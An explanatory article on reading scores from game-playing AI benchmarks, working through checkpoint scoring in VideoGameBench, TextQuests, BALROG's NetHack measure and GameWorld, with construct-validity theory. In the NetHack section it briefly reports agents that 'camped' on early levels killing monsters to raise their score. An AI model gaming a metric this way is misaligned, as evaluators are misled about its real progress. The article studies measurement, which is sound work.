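# Interpreting Scores from Game-Playing AI Benchmarks: Checkpoints, Small Percentages and General Capability

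## What a game score is, and the claims drawn from it

A game-playing benchmark is a test that scores an AI system on how far it gets in video, board or puzzle games. Programmers wrote chess and checkers programs as early as the 1950s, and researchers now use games to test large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models, all able to read images, on ten video games from the 1990s. In its headline result, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the benchmark.

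Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.48% is an average over ten games. It reached the first checkpoint in one, *Kirby's Dream Land*, and no checkpoint in the other nine. It had one attempt at each game and played through one particular piece of software, under rules that banned most kinds of help. All five models are now several generations old, so the figure applies only to spring 2025. Conclusions about other games or the model's general ability need other evidence. The score alone doesn't show that the leading AI of May 2025 was nearly helpless at something children do for fun, or that it had very little general ability.

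### How a game test runs

While a game runs, its program tracks the game state, which includes where the character stands, how much health is left and which doors are open. A player sees only part of this state, called the observation. In VideoGameBench, the observation is the raw picture on the screen. Zhang and colleagues allow neither labels drawn over the picture nor access to the memory of the emulator, the program that imitates an old console or computer. The model answers with an action in text, such as pressing the space bar or holding "Up" for two seconds. The game state changes, a new picture appears, and this repeats until the game ends or the run hits a limit.

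To play a game, a model needs a harness, which is the software that shows it the game, carries out its actions, and determines what it can remember and which tools it has. The harness in this case, VG-Agent, gives the model a description of the goal and the controls, the last few pictures of the game, and a text scratchpad that it can rewrite after every step. A game score measures the agent, which is the model and its harness together.

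The score is based on checkpoints, fixed points in a game that count as progress once the agent reaches them. Zhang and colleagues took images of these points from YouTube walkthroughs, and their software compares each frame of the agent's play with those images. The furthest match determines how much of the game the agent gets credit for. The 0.48% is therefore a progress score, and it covers a suite, a set of games whose results appear together, usually as one average. A success rate, which counts only games or tasks completed in full, would have been zero for every model in the paper. Some other benchmarks scale the result against a human baseline, the performance of people on the same games.

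### What researchers have wanted from games

AI research has used games for several purposes, and the meaning of "general" has changed with them. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts this history by what carries over from one game to the next. Very little carries over from specialist systems such as AlphaStar, which learned StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which learned Dota 2, because each had observations, rewards and training built for one game. The 2015 work on Atari games used learning to connect screen pixels to actions, which made the learning method look reusable even where the trained player was not.

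General Game Playing, a line of research from 2005, tested the method itself by requiring the same solver to play under different formal rules. DreamerV3 later used one training configuration on more than 150 tasks, though it learned a separate model for each. Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments, generates its levels procedurally so that researchers can train agents on some and test them on others.

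More ambitiously, the language-model suites of 2025 and 2026 test whether a single model can learn each game on the spot, usually with little or no training for it. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, gives models unfamiliar interactive games without written instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal as they play. Luo and colleagues warn that neither a reusable training method nor good results on new levels of a familiar game shows that a trained player can transfer to a different game. So a claim that a system is a "general" game player should specify what the system generalizes across.

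### Constructs, and the evidence that a test measures one

People care about an AI system's score on *Kirby's Dream Land* mainly because they hope it reflects something else, such as planning, memory or the ability to learn. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with their tests. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks but may still use a block test because it predicts something useful.

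A construct is the ability that a test is meant to measure. Unlike a person's height, it can't be observed directly. General capability, the ability to do well across many kinds of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, is a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct.

Cronbach and Meehl show how such evidence builds up. Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation. Now suppose the tester says that the test measures proneness to anxiety. It might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. To decide between these readings, the tester checks what else the test correlates with. It correlates with ratings of tenseness by fellow students (0.45) and with an established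 anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The ambition reading now looks weak. No single result settles the matter, and the near-zero correlations are as important as the others.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) argues that validity is a property of the meaning given to a test's scores, not of the test itself. Arguing over whether VideoGameBench is "a valid benchmark" is therefore unproductive, because its score can be a good record of progress in ten games but a poor measure of planning.

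Messick distinguishes six aspects of the evidence, including how the scoring fits what the test is meant to measure and the consequences of using the test. Four kinds of evidence matter most for interpreting a game score.

One consideration is content, meaning whether the games cover the ability in question. Zhang and colleagues chose games from popular genres (shooters, platformers, role-playing, racing, strategy, puzzles) and explain which skills each genre demands. This rationale is sensible, but it leaves the ability loosely defined, because the paper lists perception, spatial navigation and memory management among its targets and then reports one number for all of them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), drawing on work by Wallach and colleagues, describes a stricter procedure in which the tester settles on one definition of the ability for one purpose, builds the test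 to fit it, and then checks the test against it.

How the agent solves the task, or fails to, is also evidence, and the logs show this better than the score does. In *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening*, all the models noted that the way out of the starting room was at the bottom of the screen, then kept pressing "down" wherever their character stood. In *Doom II*, the agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash fired all its ammunition at an enemy that was already dead. These look like failures of perception and control. If the logs had shown sensible plans that the harness could not parse, the same scores of zero would have pointed to a problem with the harness instead.

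*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics to illustrate how scores on different benchmarks should relate. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should show some agreement (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should also distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities (discriminant validity). The same reasoning applies to games, and researchers can test it with correlations across many models.

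Another claim is that a game score predicts results elsewhere, as it should if it reflects an ability that matters there. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress on their benchmark "may translate" into progress with robots and drones. They report no data on either, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Two ways for a score to go wrong

A test can miss important parts of the construct it is meant to measure, and its scores can also reflect things unrelated to that construct. Messick calls these problems construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance, and expects to find both in every assessment. The second can lower scores, as when a history exam requires so much reading that weak readers fail it, or raise them, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. A game score can be raised in the same way if the model's training data included a walkthrough.

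VideoGameBench provides an example of the downward kind. Its games run in real time, and the models were so slow that the scene had often changed before their action arrived. So Zhang and colleagues made a Lite version, with three of the ten test games, that pauses while the model responds. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had both scored zero on *Kirby's Dream Land* in real time, but with the pause both reached the same checkpoint as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Messick concedes that what counts as irrelevant is often contentious, and here it depends on what the tester meant to measure. If that was planning, slow replies hid some of it, but if it was playing a real-time game as people do, speed is part of the ability and the zeros were fair.

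More runs do not cure this kind of distortion. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, start from the classical model of a test score:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ the true score, and ε a random error that averages out to zero. Under this model, enough repetitions bring the average close to θ. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break the assumption, because their results shift systematically with wording, settings and context. A more realistic model has extra terms:

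φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

The term s(x) stands for the effect of how a task is phrased, r(h) for settings such as the amount of randomness in the model's output, and g(c) for the surrounding context, such as standing instructions. In a game, these terms also cover the harness and the decision whether to pause. Repeating the runs reduces the influence of ε but not of the other terms. Twenty runs through a clumsy harness would therefore give a precise estimate of that agent but a misleading one of the model inside it.

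### How often benchmark builders supply the evidence

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critiques of AI benchmarks in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and found that complaints about construct validity recurred. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) quantified the problem in *Measuring what Matters*, for which 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024.

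Of those benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so roughly four in ten benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Of the papers, 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others of similar abilities, and 32.4% included a human baseline. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

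The 53.4% is probably generous, because Bean and colleagues also counted papers that merely suggested their design captured what users want. The coding also has some noise. Most papers had a single primary reviewer, and agreement was moderate in the 46 that got a second review (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The sample covers language-model benchmarks of all sorts, so it does not give a rate for game suites, and it stops before VideoGameBench. The figure is still useful as a starting expectation for a new benchmark, since a reader who assumes that somebody has checked the link between score and ability will be wrong about half the time.

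### From one run to general capability

The literature on validity describes many kinds of evidence but gives little advice on which to collect. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, made this complaint and proposed choosing evidence based on the details of the interpretation. Kane's later *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* recommends writing out the interpretation as an argument that states every inference between the test and the conclusion. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to this method, adds that testers should focus on the most questionable assumptions in the argument.

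For game scores the chain has five claims. Each needs evidence that the claim before it does not supply.

| Claim | What it asserts about the agent | New evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This run | It reached this point on this attempt | A record of the run and correct detection of the checkpoint |
| This game again | It would do about as well on another attempt | Repeated runs, with the spread between them |
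| Similar games | It would do about as well in other games of the same kind | Scores on several such games with the same harness |
| Unseen games | It can pick up a game that is new to it | Games new to both the model and the people who built the harness |
| General capability | The ability behind the score carries over to many kinds of tasks | Results outside games, and grounds for rejecting rival explanations |

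Zhang and colleagues want to know whether agents can adapt to new environments, including unseen games, and they say explicitly that they are not aiming to measure skill at specific games. Their evidence is strongest for narrower claims. The checkpoint method gives a reasonable record of each run. Their budget allowed one run per game, so they repeated Gemini 2.5 Pro on three games, found little variation, and concluded that more runs would not have changed the results much. That seems fair for agents stuck at the very beginning, but it would be less safe for an agent that only sometimes gets past a checkpoint.

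The test gives almost no evidence about how a model would do on similar games. *Kirby's Dream Land* is the only platformer among the seven public games, so its 4.8% can't be compared with a score on another platformer.

To test models on unseen games, the benchmark includes three secret titles that run on a private server. Every model scored zero on them, but the models also scored zero on nearly all the public games, so comparing the two sets shows little yet. The comparison would be more informative if an agent did well on the public games and badly on the secret ones. Secrecy stops people from building a harness around a known game, but it doesn't guarantee that the game is new to the model. As the paper acknowledges, guides and video walkthroughs exist online for virtually every game and may end up in training data.

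A game score is even weaker evidence of general capability. The paper opens by noting that models of this kind did well on coding and mathematics benchmarks that people find hard. Anyone who treats 0.48% as a measure of general capability has to explain those results away. A better reading is that the models' abilities were very uneven, and that neither the coding scores nor the game scores represented their overall capability.

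Claims drawn from high scores depend on the same chain of inferences. OpenAI Five's wins against professional Dota 2 players were strong evidence of its skill at that game, but no evidence that it could play StarCraft II, let alone do anything outside games.

### Can any set of games stand for general ability?

There is a good case for using games as tests, because they cover things that ordinary benchmarks leave out. In most benchmarks, a system answers each question once and its answer has no effect on what follows. Eriksson and colleagues criticise this one-time testing because AI systems increasingly interact with people and with other software. In a game, the agent's own actions determine what it faces next, so it has to live with its mistakes or recover from them. Games are also long enough to expose weaknesses that a quiz would miss. When the GPT-4o agent entered a new area in *Doom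 II*, it overwrote its notes on where it had already been, and then walked back and forth between the same areas.

Game outcomes are also fairly clear, such as whether a level has ended, so neither a person nor another model has to grade them. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks relied at least partly on another model for grading. Designers also make games for people to learn by playing, which provides a natural human comparison that most benchmarks lack.

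Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make the standard objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They examine how AI research treats a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general-purpose systems, and argue that no finite set of tasks can stand for general ability. A test can claim to represent a domain only if somebody has defined the domain's boundary and sampled from inside it, as an examiner samples from a syllabus. "Everything an intelligent system might do" has no such boundary, so adding tasks does not make a benchmark representative, and the selection still reflects what its makers found interesting or convenient.

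Raji and colleagues wrote about benchmarks built from datasets and largely set gameplay aside, so their objection needs some care when applied to games. Games escape part of it, because a generator such as Procgen's can produce endless new levels, and the supply of test items is therefore not finite in the ordinary sense. But all of those levels come from the same few designs, so they don't supply the missing boundary. The practical limits are also severe. Messick notes that long, realistic tasks force a trade between depth and breadth, since each takes so much time that a test can include only a few. VideoGameBench stopped at ten test games, citing their difficulty, length and diversity.

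The objection succeeds against arguments that call a suite general because of what it contains, but it is weaker against other arguments. Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation for cases where no agreed universe of content exists, and anxiety is one such case. Tests of anxiety had a record of agreeing with some measures, disagreeing with others, and predicting behaviour that the testers had not yet seen. A suite of games could in principle build up the same kind of record for general capability, but an average score over ten games is not such a record.

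## How a checkpoint score is calculated

VideoGameBench's headline score, 0.48%, comes from one checkpoint in one game. The calculation is simple enough to redo by hand, and the result depends heavily on a YouTube video and on the decision to weight ten very different games equally.

### From a walkthrough video to a percentage

For each game, Zhang and colleagues picked an online video of a person playing the whole game without cuts. Many of these videos come with timestamps for the beginning or end of levels. The researchers saved the picture at those moments, and at some other suitable ones, along with its time in the video. Each pair of picture and time is a checkpoint. When Gemini played *Pokémon Blue* on a public stream, viewers had marked its progress by hand, which would be slow across many games and models.

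A good checkpoint looks the same for every player who reaches it. In *Pokémon Red*, one of the benchmark's practice games, the player has to beat a series of bosses called gym leaders. After a win, the game always shows the player's character facing the leader, with the same background and text, whatever happened earlier.

The software has to recognise this picture when it appears in the agent's game. It does this with a perceptual hash, which turns an image into a short string of zeros and ones so that similar images get similar strings. Comparing the two images pixel by pixel would fail because a frame from an online video never quite matches the emulator's output. One simple hashing method shrinks the image to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest, which gives 64 digits.

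The software compares two strings by counting the places where they differ, which is called the Hamming distance. The strings 10110010 and 10011010 differ in the third and fifth places, so their distance is 2. By default, Zhang and colleagues treat two images as a match when the distance is below 12. On a 64-digit string this would allow up to 11 differences, or about one digit in six. The threshold can be set for each checkpoint, and for *Kirby's Dream Land* they chose values between 6 and 8.

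From all the frames of a run, the software takes the furthest checkpoint that matched, looks up its time *t* in the walkthrough, and divides by the walkthrough's length *T*:

game score = 100 × *t* / *T*

The benchmark score is the plain average of the ten game scores:

benchmark score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

Suppose a walkthrough lasts 50 minutes and has checkpoints at minutes 2 and 5. An agent that reaches both checkpoints scores 10%, even if the software misses the first one. An agent that gets stuck just before the first checkpoint scores zero.

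### Recomputing 0.48%

Gemini 2.5 Pro's only checkpoint, in *Kirby's Dream Land*, is worth 4.8%:

(4.8 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 0.48%

GPT-4o came second. It reached the first checkpoint of *Pokémon Crystal*, where the player receives a first Pokémon. That is worth 0.9%:

(0.9 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 0.09%

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached no checkpoint in any game.

The whole ranking from spring 2025 therefore depends on two checkpoints. The overall score also depends on how many games are averaged. Without the three secret games, the same play would give Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.69% and GPT-4o 0.13%. In the paused Lite version, which averages three games, the same 4.8% becomes 1.6% overall.

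The paper describes two different scoring rules. Its passage on progress tracking gives the timestamp rule above, while its passage on scoring divides each game "uniformly" by the number of checkpoints, so each of ten checkpoints would be worth 10%. The two rules agree only if the checkpoints are evenly spaced through the video. If the first of ten checkpoints came 2% of the way in, reaching it would earn 2% under the timestamp rule and 10% under the uniform rule.

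The published scores fit the timestamp rule better. Under the uniform rule, a first checkpoint worth 4.8% implies that *Kirby's Dream Land* has 21 checkpoints, which is possible, but a first checkpoint worth 0.9% implies that *Pokémon Crystal* has between 106 and 117. That is hard to believe, because the game has 16 gym badges and the researchers chose the checkpoints by hand. Anyone recomputing a newer VideoGameBench score would still need to find out which rule the code applied.

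### The weights decide who leads

Under equal weighting, *Kirby's Dream Land* and *Pokémon Crystal* count the same, although an expert finishes the first in 19 minutes and the second in more than 11 hours. The benchmark's official limit on a run is 20 times the length of the walkthrough, so dividing each limit by 20 gives these times and the other figures below.

| Game | Run limit (h:min:s) | Walkthrough (h:min:s) | Share of total time |
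|---|---|---|---|
| *Kirby's Dream Land* | 6:21:00 | 0:19:03 | 1.1% |
| *The Need for Speed* | 30:32:20 | 1:31:37 | 5.2% |
| *Link's Awakening* | 34:50:40 | 1:44:32 | 6.0% |
| *The Incredible Machine* | 43:03:00 | 2:09:09 | 7.4% |
| *Doom II* | 81:44:00 | 4:05:12 | 14.0% |
| *Civilization* | 160:15:20 | 8:00:46 | 27.5% |
| *Pokémon Crystal* | 226:30:40 | 11:19:32 | 38.8% |
| All seven public games | 583:17:00 | 29:09:51 | 100% |

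What follows is a recalculation from these published limits, not a result that Zhang and colleagues report. *Kirby's Dream Land* lasts 1,143 seconds and *Pokémon Crystal* 40,772, so the two checkpoints lie at these points:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Kirby's Dream Land*: 4.8% × 1,143 s ≈ 55 seconds
- GPT-4o in *Pokémon Crystal*: 0.9% × 40,772 s ≈ 367 seconds, or about six minutes

GPT-4o got to a point that takes an expert more than six times as long to reach, and it received less than a fifth of the credit. Now weight each game by the length of its walkthrough. The seven public games add up to 104,991 seconds:

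- GPT-4o: 367 / 104,991 ≈ 0.35%
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 55 / 104,991 ≈ 0.05%

| How the games count | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally, ten games (published) | 0.48% | 0.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| By walkthrough time, seven public games (recalculated) | 0.05% | 0.35% | GPT-4o |
| By number of checkpoints reached | 1 | 1 | Tie |

The secret games have no published lengths. Since every model scored zero on them, including them would lower both time-weighted scores but leave their order unchanged. Rounding in the published percentages doesn't change the order either.

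This doesn't make GPT-4o the better player. If games were weighted by time, *Pokémon Crystal* and *Civilization* would together make up two-thirds of the benchmark. Long walkthroughs are also long partly because of dialogue and waiting, which take little skill. Equal weighting at least keeps two long games from dominating the score. But when two agents have each reached one checkpoint, and a reasonable change of weights reverses their order, the evidence doesn't support ranking one above the other.

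These scores are now out of date. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues), a benchmark for finishing games as fast as possible, notes that most recent frontier models have completed video games. Every scoring rule gives 100% for a finished game, so the choice of rule matters most for agents that get only partway.

### Why the percentages are not equal steps

The checkpoints in *Doom II* show how uneven the spacing can be. The first level needs only two turns down a hallway, and one of the researchers, with no experience of the game, finished it in under 20 seconds. The walkthrough video lasts over four hours. If the expert in it also took 20 seconds, finishing that level would be worth about 0.14%, compared with 4.8% for the first checkpoint in *Kirby's Dream Land*. It would add only 0.014 percentage points to the headline score, so rounding could easily hide an agent's ability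 to finish the level.

Checkpoints rank agents by progress, so an agent at the third checkpoint has got further than one at the second. But the checkpoints don't show that the step from the second to the third was as hard as the step before it, or that an agent with 10% is twice as good as one with 5%. Averaging the scores treats them as if both were true.

Timestamps measure every step in an expert's time, which can be quite different from how difficult the step is for an agent. In *Link's Awakening*, the player has to talk to a man in the first house to get a shield before leaving. The GPT-4o agent stood near the man, pressed the talk button and saw no dialogue, yet concluded that they had talked. An expert leaves this room almost at once, but for this agent it was the hardest part of the game so far. A better agent might pass the room easily and then spend hours on a boss that the expert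 beats in half a minute.

#### One route through the game

Zhang and colleagues assume that every game has a fixed path that all players must follow. That is roughly right for *Pokémon*, where players wander but can't avoid the main story, but doubtful for *Civilization*. They tell the model that it can win either by conquering every other civilization or by being first to send a spaceship to Alpha Centauri, but the walkthrough shows one person's campaign. An agent that plays well towards the other kind of victory may never produce some of the pictures in the walkthrough, and would then lose credit for a choice that the rules allow.

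#### False and missed matches

Picture matching can miss a checkpoint that a model reached or credit one that it didn't. In *The Incredible Machine*, a puzzle game, a tiny textbook appears on the screen when a level is complete. The rest of the picture may look much the same, so a hash of the whole screen is a poor way to distinguish a solved puzzle from an unsolved one. Zhang and colleagues plan to compare only the relevant part of the screen in such cases. All the models scored zero on this game, so no false match raised their scores there.

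In *Kirby's Dream Land*, the risk is missing a checkpoint that the agent has reached. The screen includes a health bar, so the images may not match if the agent arrives with less health than the expert had. Differences in screen proportions between the video and the emulator can also prevent a match. A looser threshold misses fewer checkpoints but accepts more false matches.

A false match can distort the score more than a missed checkpoint, because only the furthest match counts. If the software misses a checkpoint, the agent recovers the credit at the next one it reaches. But if the software wrongly matches a picture from late in the game, the agent gets credit for everything before it. There are also many chances for a false match, because a Game Boy draws about 60 frames a second, or more than 200,000 in an hour of play.

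The paper gives no error rate for the matching and says its faults can be fixed with manual tuning. As long as each model has at most one checkpoint, a person can confirm it by watching the recording. For agents that get far into long games, it would be reasonable to ask for a sample of checkpoint matches to be checked by hand.

#### An expert who never gets lost

The walkthrough players already know the games, and the videos leave out time spent exploring. A newcomer might need several minutes to reach the point that the *Kirby's Dream Land* expert reaches in 55 seconds, mostly because they would be learning the controls. If newcomers lose more time to learning early on than later, the timestamp rule gives too small a share to the opening of a game, where all the 2025 agents were stuck.

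The score also depends on the choice of video. If a different expert reached the same first checkpoint after 55 seconds but took 30 minutes to finish the game, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for *Kirby's Dream Land* would drop from 4.8% to about 3%, and its headline score from 0.48% to about 0.3%, for the same play.

### Counting labelled objectives: TextQuests

The tester can avoid some of these problems by marking objectives inside the game instead of measuring progress by a clock. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) does this for 25 text adventures that Infocom published, mainly in the 1980s. The player reads a description of the surroundings and types commands, and a single game can take a person over 30 hours.

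The games already have built-in scores, and earlier researchers had used them. Phan and colleagues rejected them because the designers often gave points for exploring or to make a second playthrough more interesting. *The Witness* has as many as 30 different endings, and a player can finish it without coming near the maximum number of points. So the benchmark has its own list of checkpoints for each game, covering the essential puzzles and milestones on the way to the end. The score for game *g* is the largest share of them that the agent had completed at any moment in its run:

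P_g = 100 × max over all steps (checkpoints completed / checkpoints in the game)

The benchmark score is again a plain average, this time over *N* = 25 games:

average progress = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

The score uses the maximum progress reached during a run because agents can save and restore the game. Suppose a game has 20 checkpoints. An agent completes eight, gets stuck, goes back to an earlier position where it had completed five, and reaches only six before the run ends. Its score is still 8/20, or 40%. Without the maximum, the agent would lose credit for going back to try something else, as people do when they play these games.

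GPT-5 scored 37.8% in 2025, meaning that it completed an average of 37.8% of a game's labelled checkpoints. It played without hints or outside tools and was limited to 500 commands per game. With Infocom's official hint booklets in its prompt, it scored 70.0%. Neither score depends on how fast an expert plays or on image matching. Counting completed checkpoints also penalizes players less for doing things in an unusual order than scoring them by the furthest point reached does.

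Every checkpoint in a game counts equally, so one that takes a single command earns as much as one that takes fifty. A checkpoint is worth 10% in a game with 10 checkpoints and 2.5% in a game with 40. Scores therefore depend on the people who wrote the checkpoint lists, who also had to decide what counts as essential in a game with many endings.

A TextQuests score also depends on the limit of 500 commands. Phan and colleagues let several models continue to 800 and describe the extra progress as minimal. GPT-5 without hints improved modestly, from 37.8% to 41.2%, but GPT-5 mini's score rose by about a third, from 15.9% to 21.1%. Scores from longer runs should not be listed alongside standard ones.

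### Using human win rates: BALROG's NetHack score

A walkthrough or a fixed list of places doesn't work well for NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game played largely with text symbols. The game builds a new dungeon each time it is played, so there is no standard picture to look for. To win, the player must descend through the dungeon, fetch the Amulet of Yendor, and return to the surface, which players call ascending. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and almost all of an agent's play happens long before the end.

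NetHack also keeps its own score, with points for things such as killing monsters and collecting gold, but this score is a poor guide to progress. Winning scores range from a few hundred thousand points to several million, and *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) notes that experts can win while deliberately keeping their score fairly low. Agents trained to raise the score have also done so without getting far in the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition "camped" on the early levels, repeatedly killing monsters instead of going deeper.

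Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, a suite of six game environments, therefore based their measure on records of people playing. NetHack has two kinds of level. The dungeon level is how deep the character has gone, and the experience level is how strong it has become, mainly through fighting. For every human game in the dataset, the researchers recorded which levels the player reached and whether the player won. From this they estimated the chance of winning after reaching each level:

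p_D(*d*) = games won by players who reached dungeon level *d* / all games that reached dungeon level *d*

They calculated p_X(*x*) in the same way for experience level *x*. If an agent's deepest dungeon level is *d*\* and its highest experience level is *x*\*, its score is the larger of the two chances:

NetHack progress = 100 × max(p_D(*d*\*), p_X(*x*\*))

Suppose 10,000 human games reached a certain dungeon level and 300 of those games ended in a win. An agent that reaches that level scores at least 3%, and it scores more only if its experience level corresponds to a higher human win rate. The researchers set a win to 100% and the starting level to 0%. Without that 0%, an agent that never moved would score the overall human win rate.

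#### Two scores of 0.48%

Gemini 1.5 Pro's average NetHack score in 2024 was, by coincidence, also 0.48%, over five runs in which the harness supplied both text and an image of the screen. The standard error, a measure of how uncertain the average is, was the same size. When scores can't be negative, the average and its standard error are equal only if exactly one run scored above zero, so that run must have scored about 5 × 0.48 = 2.4%. Paglieri and colleagues report that the model's best run reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4.

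The 0.48% scores in NetHack and VideoGameBench measure different things. In NetHack, the score means that one run in five reached a level from which about 2.4% of human games end in a win, and the other four earned nothing. In VideoGameBench, it means that in one game out of ten, an agent reached a point that comes 55 seconds into an expert's playthrough.

The NetHack score depends on how often people win from the level reached, but it is often read as a share of the game completed. The highest average in the 2024 tests was 1.57%, from OpenAI's o1-preview with text observations. The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board* reported this as no model achieving more than "1.5 percent progress". On the benchmark's leaderboard, Paglieri and colleagues describe the combined score for all six environments as an "average completion percentage". Epoch AI, a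 research organisation that tracks AI progress, correctly explains on its *BALROG* page that the measure uses the highest dungeon level, from 1 to 50, and the highest experience level, from 1 to 30, but a reader could easily conclude from this that dungeon level 5 is worth 10%.

#### Depth without strength

A win rate is a more meaningful unit than a checkpoint count because it connects each step to the outcome players care about. But it describes people who usually reached a level with equipment, experience and some idea of what to do next, whereas an agent can reach the same level without any of these.

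*Agent Plasticity* (2026), a study of how agents improve with experience, describes an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 that, early in the experiment, dug down to dungeon level 11 while still at experience level 1. With 3 of its 18 hit points left, it prayed for help at the wrong moment and died. BALROG's rule would give this run the win rate of people who reached dungeon level 11, because it counts only the better of the two levels.

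*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* points out that greater depth doesn't always bring players closer to the amulet, because they may backtrack or enter separate areas such as the Gnomish Mines. The rule also still rewards camping, since it gives credit for experience level, which a character can raise by killing monsters on the early levels without ever going deeper.

The game's own score was a better measure in the digging example. The doomed run scored 576 points, while a later version of the agent, which had built its character up to 94 hit points, scored 25,822. For NetHack, it therefore helps to ask for both the dungeon level and the experience level alongside the progress score. Dungeon level 11 at experience level 1, for example, shows that the character went deep without getting stronger.

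## Partial progress and finished tasks

In spring 2025, every model on VideoGameBench had a success rate of zero, so only the progress score could distinguish them. By late 2026, agents on some other benchmarks were getting most of the way through long tasks but seldom finishing them. A progress score is useful in both situations, but it can't replace the success rate, and the two sometimes rank the same agents differently.

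### Why designers give partial credit

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how much of a task an agent completed before failing. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a proposal for measuring how reliably agents do long tasks, compares an agent that completes 8 of 10 subtasks with one that completes 1 of 10. Both get zero if only finished tasks count, but partial credit gives them different scores. This difference matters most on very long tasks, where every agent's success rate may be near zero.

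Scoring partial progress also shows where agents fail. In *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that type commands to a computer, each task has several separately scored checks, which distinguish a near miss from an early breakdown. The two need different fixes. An agent that never leaves the first room of a game may be misreading the screen, while one that solves nine puzzles out of ten may only need more time.

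Partial credit stops helping to rank agents once they regularly finish the tasks. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) argues that one pass-or-fail result per task is too coarse to rank the best agents, and tests this by rescoring published runs in several ways. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests, the contest score split the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. When runs earned partial credit up to the median human's result but no extra credit for beating it, all ten models fell into one group, because nearly half of all runs beat that result. On SWE-fficiency, where agents speed up existing software and fewer runs beat the expert, partial credit below the expert's level helped most in telling agents apart.

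Another weakness of progress scores is that they can reward work that never completes the task. For this reason, *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, reports a success rate beside its progress score.

### GameWorld's two scores

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for 34 browser games, including 2048, Pac-Man and a Minecraft clone. It tests 13 models. Some use raw keyboard and mouse commands, some choose from a list of named actions such as "jump right", and five do both, which makes 18 pairs of model and interface. Each game has five tasks, for a total of 170. Models get 100 actions per task, and the game pauses while they respond.

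Every task has a numerical target, such as an amount of some resource to mine. The software reads the current value straight from the game's internal state, so it avoids the picture matching that VideoGameBench relies on. It then calculates:

progress = (*q*max − *b*) / (*τ* − *b*), clipped to the range 0–1

Here *q*max is the best value the agent reached at any point in the run, *b* is the starting value, and *τ* is the target. Suppose a task starts at 20 points and the target is 120. An agent whose best value is 95 has a progress score of (95 − 20) / (120 − 20) = 75%. Because the score is clipped at 100%, an agent that reaches 150 gets the same score as one that stops at 120. The success rate is the share of runs that meet the target.

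These are the results for the leading agents and two postgraduate students, an expert and a novice, all limited to 100 actions. The expert had studied the rules and practised the controls, while the novice had never seen the games.

| Player | Interface | Success rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Keyboard and mouse | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Human novice | Keyboard and mouse | 55.3% | 64.1% |
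| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Named actions | 21.2% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Named actions | 20.6% | 40.6% |
| Seed 1.8 | Keyboard and mouse | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Named actions | 20.6% | 39.3% |

All of these models now have successors. The differences between them were small even then, since 21.2% is 36 of the 170 tasks and 20.6% is 35. When Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with two open models, the success rate typically varied by about one percentage point between runs, so a one-task lead is very little evidence that one model is better.

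The distance between agents and people depends on the column. Gemini 3 Flash made about two-thirds as much progress as the novice but finished fewer than two-fifths as many tasks. The published averages also show roughly how far each player got in the tasks they failed. If every finished task counts as 100%, the average progress on the rest is:

(progress score − success rate) / (100 − success rate)

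This gives 26% for Gemini 3 Flash, 20% for the novice and 24% for the expert. The people got no further than the agent in the tasks they failed, so their whole advantage came from finishing more tasks. The tasks the people failed were probably harder, though, so we can't conclude that the agent matched them on the tasks it failed.

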